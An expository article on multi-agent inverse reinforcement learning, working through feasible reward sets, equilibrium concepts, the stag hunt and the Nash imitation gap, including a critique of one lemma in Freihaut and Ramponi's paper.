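# Feasible reward sets in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and entropy regularization as a way to a unique equilibrium

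## Recovering rewards from the joint behaviour of several agents

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. In a survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe this as modelling another agent's preferences, which spares a designer from specifying the reward by hand.

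In multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, several agents act in one environment, each with its own reward function, and an observer tries to recover all of these functions from the agents' joint behaviour. Usually many combinations of reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and together these combinations form the feasible reward set. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) characterizes this set for agents in equilibrium and finds it too permissive to be of much use. The paper proposes assuming instead that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium, in which they favour better actions without always choosing the best one.

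A recovered reward can be used to predict behaviour in a new environment, where a copied policy may not apply, although copying the behaviour is often enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. But suppose a city replaces a roundabout with traffic lights. A recording of drivers at the roundabout would not show how they behave at traffic lights, but a correct account of what they want (to arrive soon, to avoid a collision) could still be used to predict it. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, say a recovered reward can be used to explain the expert's decisions and to teach the same task in a different environment.

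### Policies, values and Markov games

A state is a description of the situation that contains everything relevant to what happens next. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual device is discounting: a reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π from state s is the expected discounted total,

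V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 3 per step has value 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

A Markov game generalizes a Markov decision process to n agents. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), where a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is the joint action. The agents choose their actions simultaneously and independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Agent i has a reward function Rᵢ(s, a), which depends on the whole joint action. For example, a driver's reward for pulling out depends on whether the other car pulls out too. A reward profile consists of one reward function for each agent.

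Since each agent's value now depends on everybody's policy, "optimal" has no meaning for one agent in isolation. The standard substitute is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i. Then (πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is a Nash equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

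An observer knows a Markov game except for its rewards and has seen the agents play one Nash equilibrium. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as all reward profiles under which that joint policy satisfies these inequalities.

### The stag hunt

A small game makes the definitions concrete. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* tells, two hunters lose track of each other while pursuing a stag. Neither can bring it down alone. Each must decide whether to keep after the stag, trusting the other to do the same, or to settle for a hare. Let the payoffs be 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare, and 0 each otherwise. Four letters stand for one hunter's payoffs, which are the same for both hunters:

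| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | A = 3 | C = 0 |
| **You hunt hare** | B = 0 | D = 1 |

In the story a lone hare hunter still eats, so B would be above 0. Setting it to 0 means the hunters are rewarded only when they make the same choice. It also brings the game close to the stag hunt in Freihaut and Ramponi's experiments, a Markov game in which the two ways of matching lead to two different states and both kinds of mismatch lead to a third.

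Suppose the other hunter hunts stag with probability q. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 3q and hunting hare 1 − q, so stag is better when q > 1/4 and hare is better when q < 1/4. If q > 1/4, a hunter's best reply is to hunt stag for certain, and the partner's best reply to that is also stag, so both hunting stag is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, q < 1/4 leads to both hunting hare. At q = 1/4 a hunter is indifferent and may mix in any proportion, but her partner is indifferent only if she also hunts stag with probability 1/4, which gives a third and last equilibrium. With general payoffs, when A > B and D > C, the mixing probability is (D − C)/((A − B) + (D − C)), which here is 1/(3 + 1) = 1/4.

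In the three equilibria, each hunter's expected reward is 3 when both hunt stag, 1 when both hunt hare, and 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 when both mix. If the hunters repeat the game every day, as a Markov game with one state and γ = 0.9, these rewards become values of 30, 10 and 7.5.

Both hunters hunting hare is a Nash equilibrium even though they would gain by switching to stag together, because the definition considers only one agent's change at a time. This affects which rewards count as feasible. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on agents with a single shared reward, calls a reward feasible when the agents' joint policy is optimal under it. If two hunters both hunt hare, this definition excludes their true payoffs, because hunting stag together would give them more. It does so even though the payoffs are the same for both hunters and a shared reward therefore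 describes them correctly. The Nash definition keeps the true payoffs in the feasible set, but the set is larger.

### Where the feasible set comes from

The idea of a set of rewards began with the single-agent case. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the large size of this set, which they called degeneracy, as the key difficulty. The set always contains the reward that is 0 everywhere, which is of no practical use because it makes every policy optimal, as Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They also show that the size of the set varies with the environment. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and an agent that could move freely between two rooms always stays in whichever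 one it is in. Its policy is optimal only if both rooms give the same reward, so only constant rewards fit. In other environments infinitely many rewards fit, even if those that differ only by rescaling or an added constant are counted as one.

For years researchers dealt with degeneracy by adding a criterion that picks one reward. Ng and Russell themselves suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Any result about how well such a method works then depends partly on the criterion. To avoid this dependence, Metelli and colleagues studied the whole feasible set. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits them with the first analysis of how many samples it takes to estimate that set, which earlier work had treated only implicitly.

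Their description of the set follows from two observations. Let V be the expert's value function under the candidate reward r, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a once and then returning to the expert's policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

If the expert is optimal, every action she plays has Q(s, a) = V(s), because otherwise she could do better by shifting probability between actions. Every action she never plays has Q(s, a) = V(s) − ζ(s, a) for some shortfall ζ(s, a) ≥ 0. Solving for r gives

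r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − ζ(s, a), with ζ(s, a) = 0 wherever the expert plays a.

Conversely, any choice of V and of non-negative shortfalls produces a feasible reward, as long as the shortfall is zero for the actions the expert takes. The demonstrations don't determine the size of the shortfall for other actions, so an action the expert avoids may be nearly as good as hers or far worse.

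Two kinds of freedom in this formula are harmless as long as the environment stays the same. One is the freedom to add a constant c to the reward at every step, which raises the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ) and so changes no comparison between policies. Adding 5 to each of the hunters' payoffs makes them 8, 5, 5 and 6. The indifference condition becomes 3q + 5 = (1 − q) + 5, and q is still 1/4.

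The other is a state potential: pick any function Φ of the state, and add Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) to the reward. Along any path the added terms telescope,

[Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁)] + γ[Φ(s₁) − γΦ(s₂)] + … = Φ(s₀),

so every policy gains the same amount, Φ(s₀), from the same starting state. (A constant c is the special case in which Φ equals c/(1 − γ) everywhere.) Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, proved that such potentials, along with positive rescaling, preserve the optimal policy, and that any other transformation may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the environment. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) took the result from one agent to general-sum Markov games, those in which the agents' interests may partly conflict and partly coincide. The telescoping sum shows why it carries over: each agent's own potential shifts all of that agent's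 values equally, whatever the others do, so no deviation becomes more or less attractive.

Shaping a reward is no longer harmless when the environment changes. Suppose a robot in a hall can enter room L through the left door or room R through the right door, and stays for good in the room it enters. Its true reward is 1 for choosing left and 0 for everything else, and γ = 0.9, so it goes left. Shaping this reward with Φ(L) = 10 and Φ = 0 in the hall and in room R changes the reward for choosing left to 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 and the reward for each step inside L to 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The total discounted reward is still −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 for going left and 0 for going right, so both the true and the shaped reward belong to the feasible set.

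A builder then swaps the corridors, so the left door leads to R and the right door to L. The robot still goes left under the true reward. Under the shaped reward, left is worth −8 and right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a robot trained on it would go right.

Metelli and colleagues get round this by assuming that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the new one. This is a strong assumption, and it fails for the two doors, but they regard it as unavoidable when the observer has seen the expert in only one environment. Observing more can replace the assumption. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for rewards to transfer to any transition probabilities when the observer learns from at least two experts in sufficiently different environments. The question is still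 open, and in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the learner chooses which environments to watch the expert in.

### Several equilibria, several values

The single-agent problem is ambiguous, but under any given reward all optimal policies have the same value from every state, because each is at least as good as every other policy. So if an observer recovers the true reward exactly, a newly trained agent may act differently from the expert but will do just as well in the same environment. A wrong reward from the feasible set does not guarantee this, as the zero reward shows, but any loss in performance then comes entirely from the error in the reward.

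Nash equilibria of the same general-sum game can have different values. The three equilibria of the stag hunt, for example, have values 3, 1 and 3/4 under the same payoff table. Each equilibrium condition holds the other agents' policies fixed, and those policies differ between equilibria, so the conditions never compare one equilibrium with another. In two-player zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria have the same value.

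Suppose an observer watches two hunters take a stag every day and recovers their payoffs without error. If she trains two new hunters on those payoffs until they reach a Nash equilibrium, they may still hunt hare, for a payoff of 1 each. If she trains them separately, one may settle on stag and the other on hare, and then both get nothing. With a single agent, a perfectly recovered reward guarantees performance as good as the expert's, but with several agents it leaves open which equilibrium they will reach. Game theorists call this difficulty equilibrium selection.

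Freihaut and Ramponi call the variation in equilibrium values the first fundamental difference between the single-agent and multi-agent problems. Single-agent theory evaluates a recovered reward by how far the resulting policy falls short of the optimal value, but a general-sum game may have no single optimal value. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore measure how much any agent could gain by deviating from the learned joint policy under the true rewards.

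Much of the earlier work on inverse learning in games returned a single choice of rewards that fits the data, rather than the whole feasible set. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) lists only two recent exceptions that study how to learn the entire set, one of them by Freihaut and Ramponi. A single answer can hide how much the data leave open. In the stag hunt, two hunters who always take the stag reveal that A is at least B, but they reveal nothing about C and D, which determine whether both hunting hare is also an equilibrium.

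## The set of rewards consistent with one observed Nash equilibrium

The inequality A ≥ B is a simple case of a condition that works in any Markov game. When the other agents' policies are fixed, an agent is in effect acting alone in a stochastic environment, so the single-agent description of feasible rewards applies to it.

### Holding the other agents fixed

Fix the policies π₋ᵢ of everyone except agent i. When she takes an action, her expected reward and the chance of each next state are averages over what the others might do at that moment:

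R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) P(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

summing over the others' joint actions a₋ᵢ. Freihaut and Ramponi call R̄ᵢ the average reward. If a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability 1/4, for example, her average reward for hunting stag is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4, and any state that follows a joint stag hunt comes about with probability 1/4 when she hunts stag and never when she hunts hare.

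The observed policies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in the single-agent problem that R̄ᵢ and P̄ᵢ make up. In the notation of the single-agent formula, this happens when there are a function Vᵢ of the state and shortfalls ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≥ 0 such that

R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) + γ Σ P̄ᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) Vᵢ(s′) = Vᵢ(s) − ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) for every state s and every action aᵢ,

with ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) = 0 on the support, meaning the actions that agent i plays with positive probability in s. The feasible reward set consists of all reward profiles for which every agent has such a Vᵢ and ζᵢ.

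As in the single-agent case, an equilibrium satisfies the equation when we set Vᵢ to agent i's value under the observed joint policy and ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) to the value she loses by taking aᵢ once in state s and then returning to that policy.

Conversely, suppose some Vᵢ and ζᵢ satisfy the equation. Averaging it over the agent's own policy removes ζᵢ and leaves Vᵢ(s) equal to her expected reward plus γ times the expected Vᵢ(s′). Since γ < 1, the only solution to this recursion is her value function under the joint policy, so Vᵢ is that function. Because ζᵢ ≥ 0, deviating for one step and then returning to her policy never increases her expected return. Deviating for two steps doesn't either, because the second deviation is a one-step deviation from the state the first one reached, and the same argument covers any finite number of steps. Discounting makes the effect of deviations after many steps negligible,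 so no alternative policy gives her a higher expected return.

In a game with several states, the equation can leave some rewards unconstrained. Suppose the hunters play the stag hunt once, with the payoffs 3, 0, 0 and 1, and then stay for good in one of three states, depending on whether both hunted stag, both hunted hare, or their choices differed. The two matching states pay each hunter 1 per step and the mismatch state pays 0. With γ = 0.9, a matching state is worth 10. If both hunt stag, each gets 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12. A hunter who switched to hare would get 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so her shortfall for hare is 12. Neither hunter can reach the hare state by changing only her own action, so the equation at the starting state doesn't involve it. A reward of 100 per step in the hare state therefore fits the observed behaviour as well as a reward of 1.

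Freihaut and Ramponi also eliminate Vᵢ, extending a two-player result of Lin and colleagues to any number of agents. Their condition is

(π − π̃)(I − γPπ)⁻¹Rᵢ ≥ 0.

The vector (I − γPπ)⁻¹Rᵢ contains agent i's value for each state and joint action. Multiplying it by π averages these values over the joint actions the agents play, and multiplying by π̃ does the same with agent i switched to one fixed action. The condition must hold for every action she could switch to. Given the policies and the transitions, the condition is a list of linear inequalities in Rᵢ. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards therefore gives another feasible reward, so each agent's feasible rewards form a convex cone with the zero reward at its tip. Each agent's inequalities contain only her own reward function, so any feasible reward for one agent can be paired with any feasible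 reward for another.

### Pure and mixed play in the stag hunt

A one-shot game has no future payoffs, so the equation only requires that all the actions an agent plays have the same expected payoff and that no other action has a higher one. The same conditions apply when the hunters repeat the game every day. The game has a single state, so the value of the future doesn't depend on what a hunter does today and cancels when we compare actions.

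If both hunt stag, the only condition is that A ≥ B for each hunter. The hunters' payoffs may differ, so the observer has eight unknowns and two inequalities. Payoffs against a partner who hunts hare are unconstrained. The hunters' true payoffs (A, B, C, D) = (3, 0, 0, 1) are feasible, but so are (3, 0, 0, −50) and (0, 0, 7, 2), and some of these alternatives create equilibria that the true game doesn't have.

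If both hunt stag with probability 1/4, each hunter must be indifferent, so

A/4 + 3C/4 = B/4 + 3D/4, or A − B = 3(D − C).

The true payoffs satisfy this, since 3 − 0 = 3 × (1 − 0). So do the payoffs (0, 3, 1, 0), under which a hunter does best to choose whatever her partner doesn't. Against a partner who hunts stag with probability 1/4, stag then yields 3/4 × 1 = 3/4 and hare yields 1/4 × 3 = 3/4. An observer who sees this mixed equilibrium therefore can't tell whether the hunters want to make the same choice or different ones.

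The coefficients 1/4 and 3/4 in a hunter's equation come from her partner's policy, not her own. If she hunted stag half the time and her partner did not change, the equation for her own payoffs would stay the same, but the equation for her partner's payoffs would become A + C = B + D. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, how often an agent plays each action is therefore evidence about the other agents' rewards. Her policy constrains her own rewards only through which actions she plays.

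However, the feasible set depends heavily on whether an agent plays an action at all. If the partner always hunts stag and so does she, her payoffs must satisfy A ≥ B, but if she hunts hare one day in a thousand, they must satisfy A = B. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* includes a similar example, in which the feasible set jumps from a region to a line although the two policies are almost the same. This jump causes difficulty when the policies have to be estimated from a finite recording.

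### Counting conditions and unknowns

The two hunts are extreme cases of a general count. Let agent 1 have m actions and agent 2 have n. Agent 1's payoff table has mn entries. If she plays k of her m actions, their average payoffs must all be equal, which gives k − 1 equalities, and each of the m − k actions she avoids gives one inequality. The total is m − 1 conditions whatever k is. An equality reduces the dimension of the feasible set by one, while an inequality cuts away a part of the space and leaves the dimension as it was. With ten actions each, agent 1's table has 100 entries:

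| Actions agent 1 plays | Equalities | Inequalities | Dimension of her feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 97 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 91 |

A third agent with ten actions would raise the number of entries to 1,000 and leave the number of conditions at 9. In a Markov game, the equation has m conditions in each state but also one free number, V(s), which again leaves m − 1 conditions per state.

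Some of this freedom is harmless. In a one-shot game, adding a constant to all of agent 1's payoffs against one particular action of agent 2 doesn't change agent 1's incentives. If an observer adds 5 to both A and B, for instance, a hunter gets 5 more whenever her partner hunts stag, whatever she does herself. In a game with several states, the same change can matter, because an agent might act now to reach a state in which the others take the favoured action. In the ten-by-ten game, these harmless changes account for 10 of the 100 dimensions. The other 90 describe how agent 1's payoffs differ between her own actions, and these differences determine her behaviour in any equilibrium. The nine conditions leave most of these 90 dimensions open.

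For the stag hunt, the same reduction leaves two numbers per hunter, A − B and D − C, which are coordinates in a plane. If the observed equilibrium is both hunting stag, the feasible set is the half-plane A − B ≥ 0. If it is the mixed equilibrium, the feasible set is the line A − B = 3(D − C), which contains the true game at (3, 1).

### An explicit formula for pure equilibria

The equation for the averages is implicit in the sense that it doesn't give the reward of any single joint action. Freihaut and Ramponi's appendix also offers an explicit formula for pure equilibria, those in which every agent always takes the same action in a given state. In the notation used here it is

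Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − ζᵢ(s, a) · 1{agent i does not play aᵢ} · 1{the others play a₋ᵢ},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The lemma states that a reward is feasible if and only if the formula holds for every joint action, with some Vᵢ and some non-negative ζᵢ.

The "only if" half is wrong. When the others never play a₋ᵢ, the last factor is 0 and the formula fixes the reward exactly, given Vᵢ. In the one-shot hunt with both hunting stag, Vᵢ equals A, so the formula requires C = D = A and B ≤ A. This excludes the hunters' true payoffs, under which hunting stag together is an equilibrium. It also contradicts the paper's stag hunt example, in which observing both hunt stag leaves every payoff against a partner who hunts hare unconstrained. The February 2025 preprint has the same pair of indicators.

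The slip is in the step of the proof that starts from a feasible reward and sets ζᵢ(s, a) to the gap between the value Vᵢ(s) and the value of the joint action a. For actions the others never take, this gap can be positive or negative, and the indicator multiplies it by zero. An earlier lemma in the same appendix, which averages over the others' play, states the condition correctly.

One way to repair the formula is to add a term for the part of the reward that the averages don't show:

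Rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) − ζᵢ(s, aᵢ) + fᵢ(s, a),

where ζᵢ is as before and fᵢ is any function whose average over the others' actual play is zero, for each state and each action of agent i. Taking the average of both sides gives back the implicit equation, and for any feasible reward one can solve for fᵢ and find that it averages to zero. The formula covers mixed equilibria as well. In the stag hunt with both hunting stag, V = 3 and the shortfall for hare is 3. Then f is 0 against stag, and against hare it is −3 if the hunter hunts stag and 1 if she hunts hare, which gives C = 3 − 3 = 0 and D = 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If both mix, V = 3/4 and there is no shortfall. For a hunter who hunts stag, f is then 9/4 against stag and −3/4 against hare, and 1/4 × 9/4 − 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.

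The mistake has limited consequences. Every reward that the uncorrected formula produces is feasible, but the formula misses almost all other feasible rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the number of samples needed for pure equilibria starts from this formula, but the proof compares a true reward with an estimated one built from the same components, and using the same f in both makes it cancel. Their argument that one observed equilibrium is not enough relies on the definition of the feasible set, not on the formula.

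### Correlated play and other equilibrium concepts

So far the agents have chosen their actions independently, as the previous section's definition of a Markov game requires. Much work on learning in games uses weaker notions of equilibrium that allow the agents' actions to depend on a shared signal. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) defines Nash equilibrium for independent policies but then adopts a weaker notion, because computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general-sum Markov games. This raises the question of whether assuming a weaker notion would give a larger set of rewards.

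In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action from a distribution p that everybody knows and privately tells each agent her part. No agent can gain by replacing the action she hears with another one:

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′, summing over a₋ᵢ.

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent who wants to deviate must commit to one action before hearing her recommendation. The inequality is the same except that the sum also runs over aᵢ, so there is one condition for each aᵢ′.

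Suppose the agents play independently, so that p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = πᵢ(aᵢ) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ). Summing over a₋ᵢ turns payoffs into average payoffs, and the correlated equilibrium condition becomes πᵢ(aᵢ) [R̄ᵢ(aᵢ) − R̄ᵢ(aᵢ′)] ≥ 0. This means that no action has a higher average payoff than one the agent plays, which is the Nash condition. The coarse correlated condition becomes Σ πᵢ(aᵢ) R̄ᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ R̄ᵢ(aᵢ′), so the agent's expected payoff is at least that of any fixed action, which is also the Nash condition. In a Markov game, the same argument applies in each state, with action values in place of payoffs. So if the demonstrators act independently, the Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium concepts all give the same feasible reward set, and an observer who worries that Nash equilibrium is too strict gains nothing by assuming a weaker concept.

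Nash and correlated equilibrium put different constraints on the payoffs when the players' actions are correlated. Suppose half the days are clear and half are cloudy, and the hunters look at the sky each morning and hunt stag together when it is clear and hare together when it is cloudy. This is a correlated equilibrium if A ≥ B and D ≥ C, and the true payoffs satisfy both. An observer who recorded each hunter separately would see each one hunt stag half the time. If she assumed they chose independently, she would conclude that A + C = B + D and rule out the true payoffs, because 3 + 0 is not equal to 0 + 1.

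With two actions per agent, the correlated and coarse correlated conditions still coincide, since committing to hare changes a hunter's behaviour only on the days she would have hunted stag. With a third action, they can differ. Suppose each hunter can also fish, which gives her 0 when her partner hunts stag and 2 when her partner hunts hare. On a cloudy day, she would get 2 from fishing instead of 1 from hunting hare, so their routine is not a correlated equilibrium. But committing to fishing every day would give her an average of (0 + 2)/2 = 1, which is less than the (3 + 1)/2 = 2 she gets from following the sky. These payoffs therefore belong to the feasible set for coarse correlated equilibrium but not to the one for correlated equilibrium.

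In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) study the inverse problem for correlated equilibrium, but describe a set of behaviours instead of a set of rewards. They look for a predicted distribution over joint actions that is rational whatever the unknown rewards are. Written directly, this requirement multiplies unknown rewards by unknown probabilities, which makes the optimization problem non-convex. They show that it is equivalent to a set of linear constraints that use the observed behaviour in place of the rewards.

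### Computing rewards that fit

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game with known payoffs is hard even for two players. The conditions involve products of the players' unknown probabilities, and one must also work out which actions each player uses. In the inverse problem, the observer already knows the probabilities and only the payoffs are unknown, so linear programming can find payoffs that satisfy the conditions. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) conclude in *Inverse Game Theory* that a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute but easy to rationalize.

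Size is still a problem because the number of payoffs grows exponentially with the number of players, and soon there are too many to write down. With 20 players and two actions each, every player has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 payoffs. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore study succinct games, in which a few parameters determine all the payoffs. For example, in a graphical game, players are nodes of a network and a player's payoff depends only on her own action and those of her neighbours. If each player has two actions, a player with three neighbours needs only 2⁴ = 16 parameters.

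The equilibrium condition still sums over every combination of the other players' actions, 2¹⁹ of them in this example. Kuleshov and Schrijvers avoid the sum by rearranging it. For each parameter, they compute the probability that the others' actions bring that parameter into play, given the player's own action. In a graphical game this is a product of the neighbours' probabilities. In a congestion game, where drivers choose routes and the delay on a road depends on how many use it, they need the probability that exactly L other drivers take the road, which they compute by adding drivers one at a time. These probabilities are the coefficients of a small linear program, which Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove can be solved in polynomial time for graphical, congestion, scheduling and several other classes of games. Similarly, in the forward direction, from payoffs to equilibrium, the lecture notes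 *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explain that a correlated equilibrium of a succinct game can be computed efficiently if its expected payoffs can.

A linear program returns one point of the feasible set, and that point may be useless. To exclude the zero solution, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's parameters to sum to 1, but in a graphical game equal parameters still satisfy every constraint. They suggest avoiding this by restricting the parameters to non-negative values and choosing the solution with maximum entropy, but that selects the equal parameters, because maximum entropy spreads the total as evenly as possible. For the stag hunt it gives A = B = C = D = 1/4, under which a hunter doesn't care what anyone does. Cui, Yu and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inverse Game Theory*, propose a method for general multi-player games that picks the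 incenter, a point well inside the set of compatible payoffs.

The problem becomes much harder when the observer doesn't know the structure of the game, such as who is whose neighbour. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding both the structure and the payoffs is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient method. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a series of observed games. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three statements of the form "x is true" or "x is false", and solving it means assigning true or false to each variable so that every clause has at least one correct statement. The proof turns each clause into a game and each variable into a player. In every game, one special player is connected to one of three others, and the observer doesn't know which. Choosing a connection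 corresponds to choosing which statement makes the clause true. A player who was connected as "true" in one game and as "false" in another would have to strictly prefer each of her two actions to the other, which no payoffs allow. Finding a consistent set of connections therefore solves the puzzle.

The hardness in these theorems comes from the unknown structure, although Freihaut and Ramponi summarize them as indicating that one can't expect polynomial-time algorithms for the inverse Nash problem without further assumptions. A Nash equilibrium is an especially simple input for Kuleshov and Schrijvers's method, because the players act independently. In the games that Freihaut and Ramponi study, the observer knows the states, the actions and who is playing. If she also knows the transition probabilities and the policies, the unknowns are R and V. The equilibrium conditions are linear in R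 and V, so she can find a feasible reward in time polynomial in the size of the reward table, though that table still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

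## What unobserved equilibria do to the set and to agents trained on it

An observer who sees one equilibrium of a game usually doesn't know whether the game has others. Rewards that fit the equilibrium she saw may create equilibria that the true game lacks, or remove ones that it has. Seeing each of the others would add conditions and shrink the set of feasible rewards. If her recording mixes groups of agents that settled on different equilibria, she may rule out the true rewards.

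### Equilibria that appear and disappear

Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate the first effect with two altered stag hunts. Both are feasible for an observer who has seen the hunters hunt stag together.

| | A | B | C | D | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both stag; both hare |
| First altered game | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | both stag |
| Second altered game | 2 | 2 | −1 | −10 | both stag; one stag and one hare, either way round |

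In the first altered game, against a partner who hunts stag, stag pays 2 and hare pays 0. Against a partner who hunts hare, stag pays 0 and hare pays −1. Stag is better whatever the partner does, so the equilibrium in which both hunt hare and the mixed equilibrium disappear. Two agents trained on these payoffs will hunt stag together, which is fine in the true game. But if one of them plays the true game with a partner who always hunts hare, it will keep hunting stag and get 0, when hunting hare would pay 1.

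The second altered game is worse. A hunter gets 2 from either choice if the partner hunts stag, but −1 from stag and −10 from hare if the partner hunts hare. So when one hunts stag and the other hare, neither can gain by switching, and the mismatch is an equilibrium. In the true game, a mismatch gives both hunters 0, and either would gain by switching. The altered game has infinitely many equilibria, because any pair of policies in which at least one hunter always hunts stag is an equilibrium.

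These new equilibria exist only if A = B. The observed behaviour requires A ≥ B, and the hunter who hunts hare in the mismatch would switch to stag unless B ≥ A. If the recovered payoffs made A even slightly larger than B, neither mismatch would be an equilibrium. Any new pure equilibrium that differs from the observed one in a single agent's action depends on a tie in the same way.

A new equilibrium in which both agents act differently doesn't require a tie between payoffs. Suppose no hares are left, so B = D = 0, while A = 3 and a lone stag hunter can still catch something worth 1, so C = 1. Hunting stag is then always better, so the only equilibrium is for both agents to hunt stag. An observer who sees this equilibrium can't rule out the ordinary stag hunt payoffs (3, 0, 0, 1), because they also satisfy A ≥ B. Under those payoffs, both agents hunting hare is an equilibrium too, and it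 remains one if all the payoffs change slightly.

Unobserved equilibria can also exist without ties when the observed equilibrium is mixed. The payoffs (0, 3, 1, 0) from the previous section fit two hunters who each hunt stag a quarter of the time. That game also has two pure equilibria, in which one hunter hunts stag and the other hunts hare. Both are strict, because a hunter who switched alone would lose 3 or 1.

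### The Nash imitation gap

To say how much harm a wrong reward does, one needs a measure of how badly the trained agents behave in the true game. Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash imitation gap. For a learned joint policy π̂ and true rewards R it is

E(π̂, R) = max over agents i, and over policies πᵢ′, of [Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)],

where the values come from the true rewards. It is the most that any one agent could gain by deviating while the others keep to the learned policy. The gap is 0 if π̂ is a Nash equilibrium of the true game and positive if it isn't.

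Suppose the hunters repeat the true stag hunt every day, with γ = 0.9. If training on the second altered game leaves one hunting stag and the other hare, each has a value of 0. The hare hunter could switch and get 3 a day, worth 30, and the stag hunter could switch and get 1 a day, worth 10. The gap is the larger of these gains, 30. In the game without hares, two agents who learned to hunt hare get nothing, and either could get 1 a day by hunting stag, so the gap is 10.

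The gap measures only whether the learned policy is stable under the true rewards, because it compares each agent's value with what she could get by changing only her own policy. Two agents who learn to hunt hare in the ordinary stag hunt have a gap of 0, even though each has a value of 10 where the demonstrators had 30. Someone who wants the new agents to do as well as the demonstrators needs a further criterion.

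### How bad the gap can get

Freihaut and Ramponi prove that training on a feasible reward can lead to a gap of order 1/(1 − γ), even if the observer knows the demonstrators' equilibrium exactly. Their proof constructs a game. Two agents start in a state where each chooses a₁ or a₂. They then move to one of three states, depending on whether both chose a₁, both chose a₂ or their choices differed, and stay there for good. In the true game both agents want to match, but they disagree about how:

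| | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward | Reward per step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose a₁ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both choose a₂ | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Choices differ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The observer sees both agents choose a₁. The proof then supposes that she recovers a reward profile that closely resembles the second altered stag hunt. In the starting state, an agent gets 2 for either action if the other agent chooses a₁. If the other chooses a₂, the agent gets −1 for a₁ and −2 for a₂. The states that follow a mismatch or two choices of a₁ each give 1 per step, and the state that follows two choices of a₂ gives −1.

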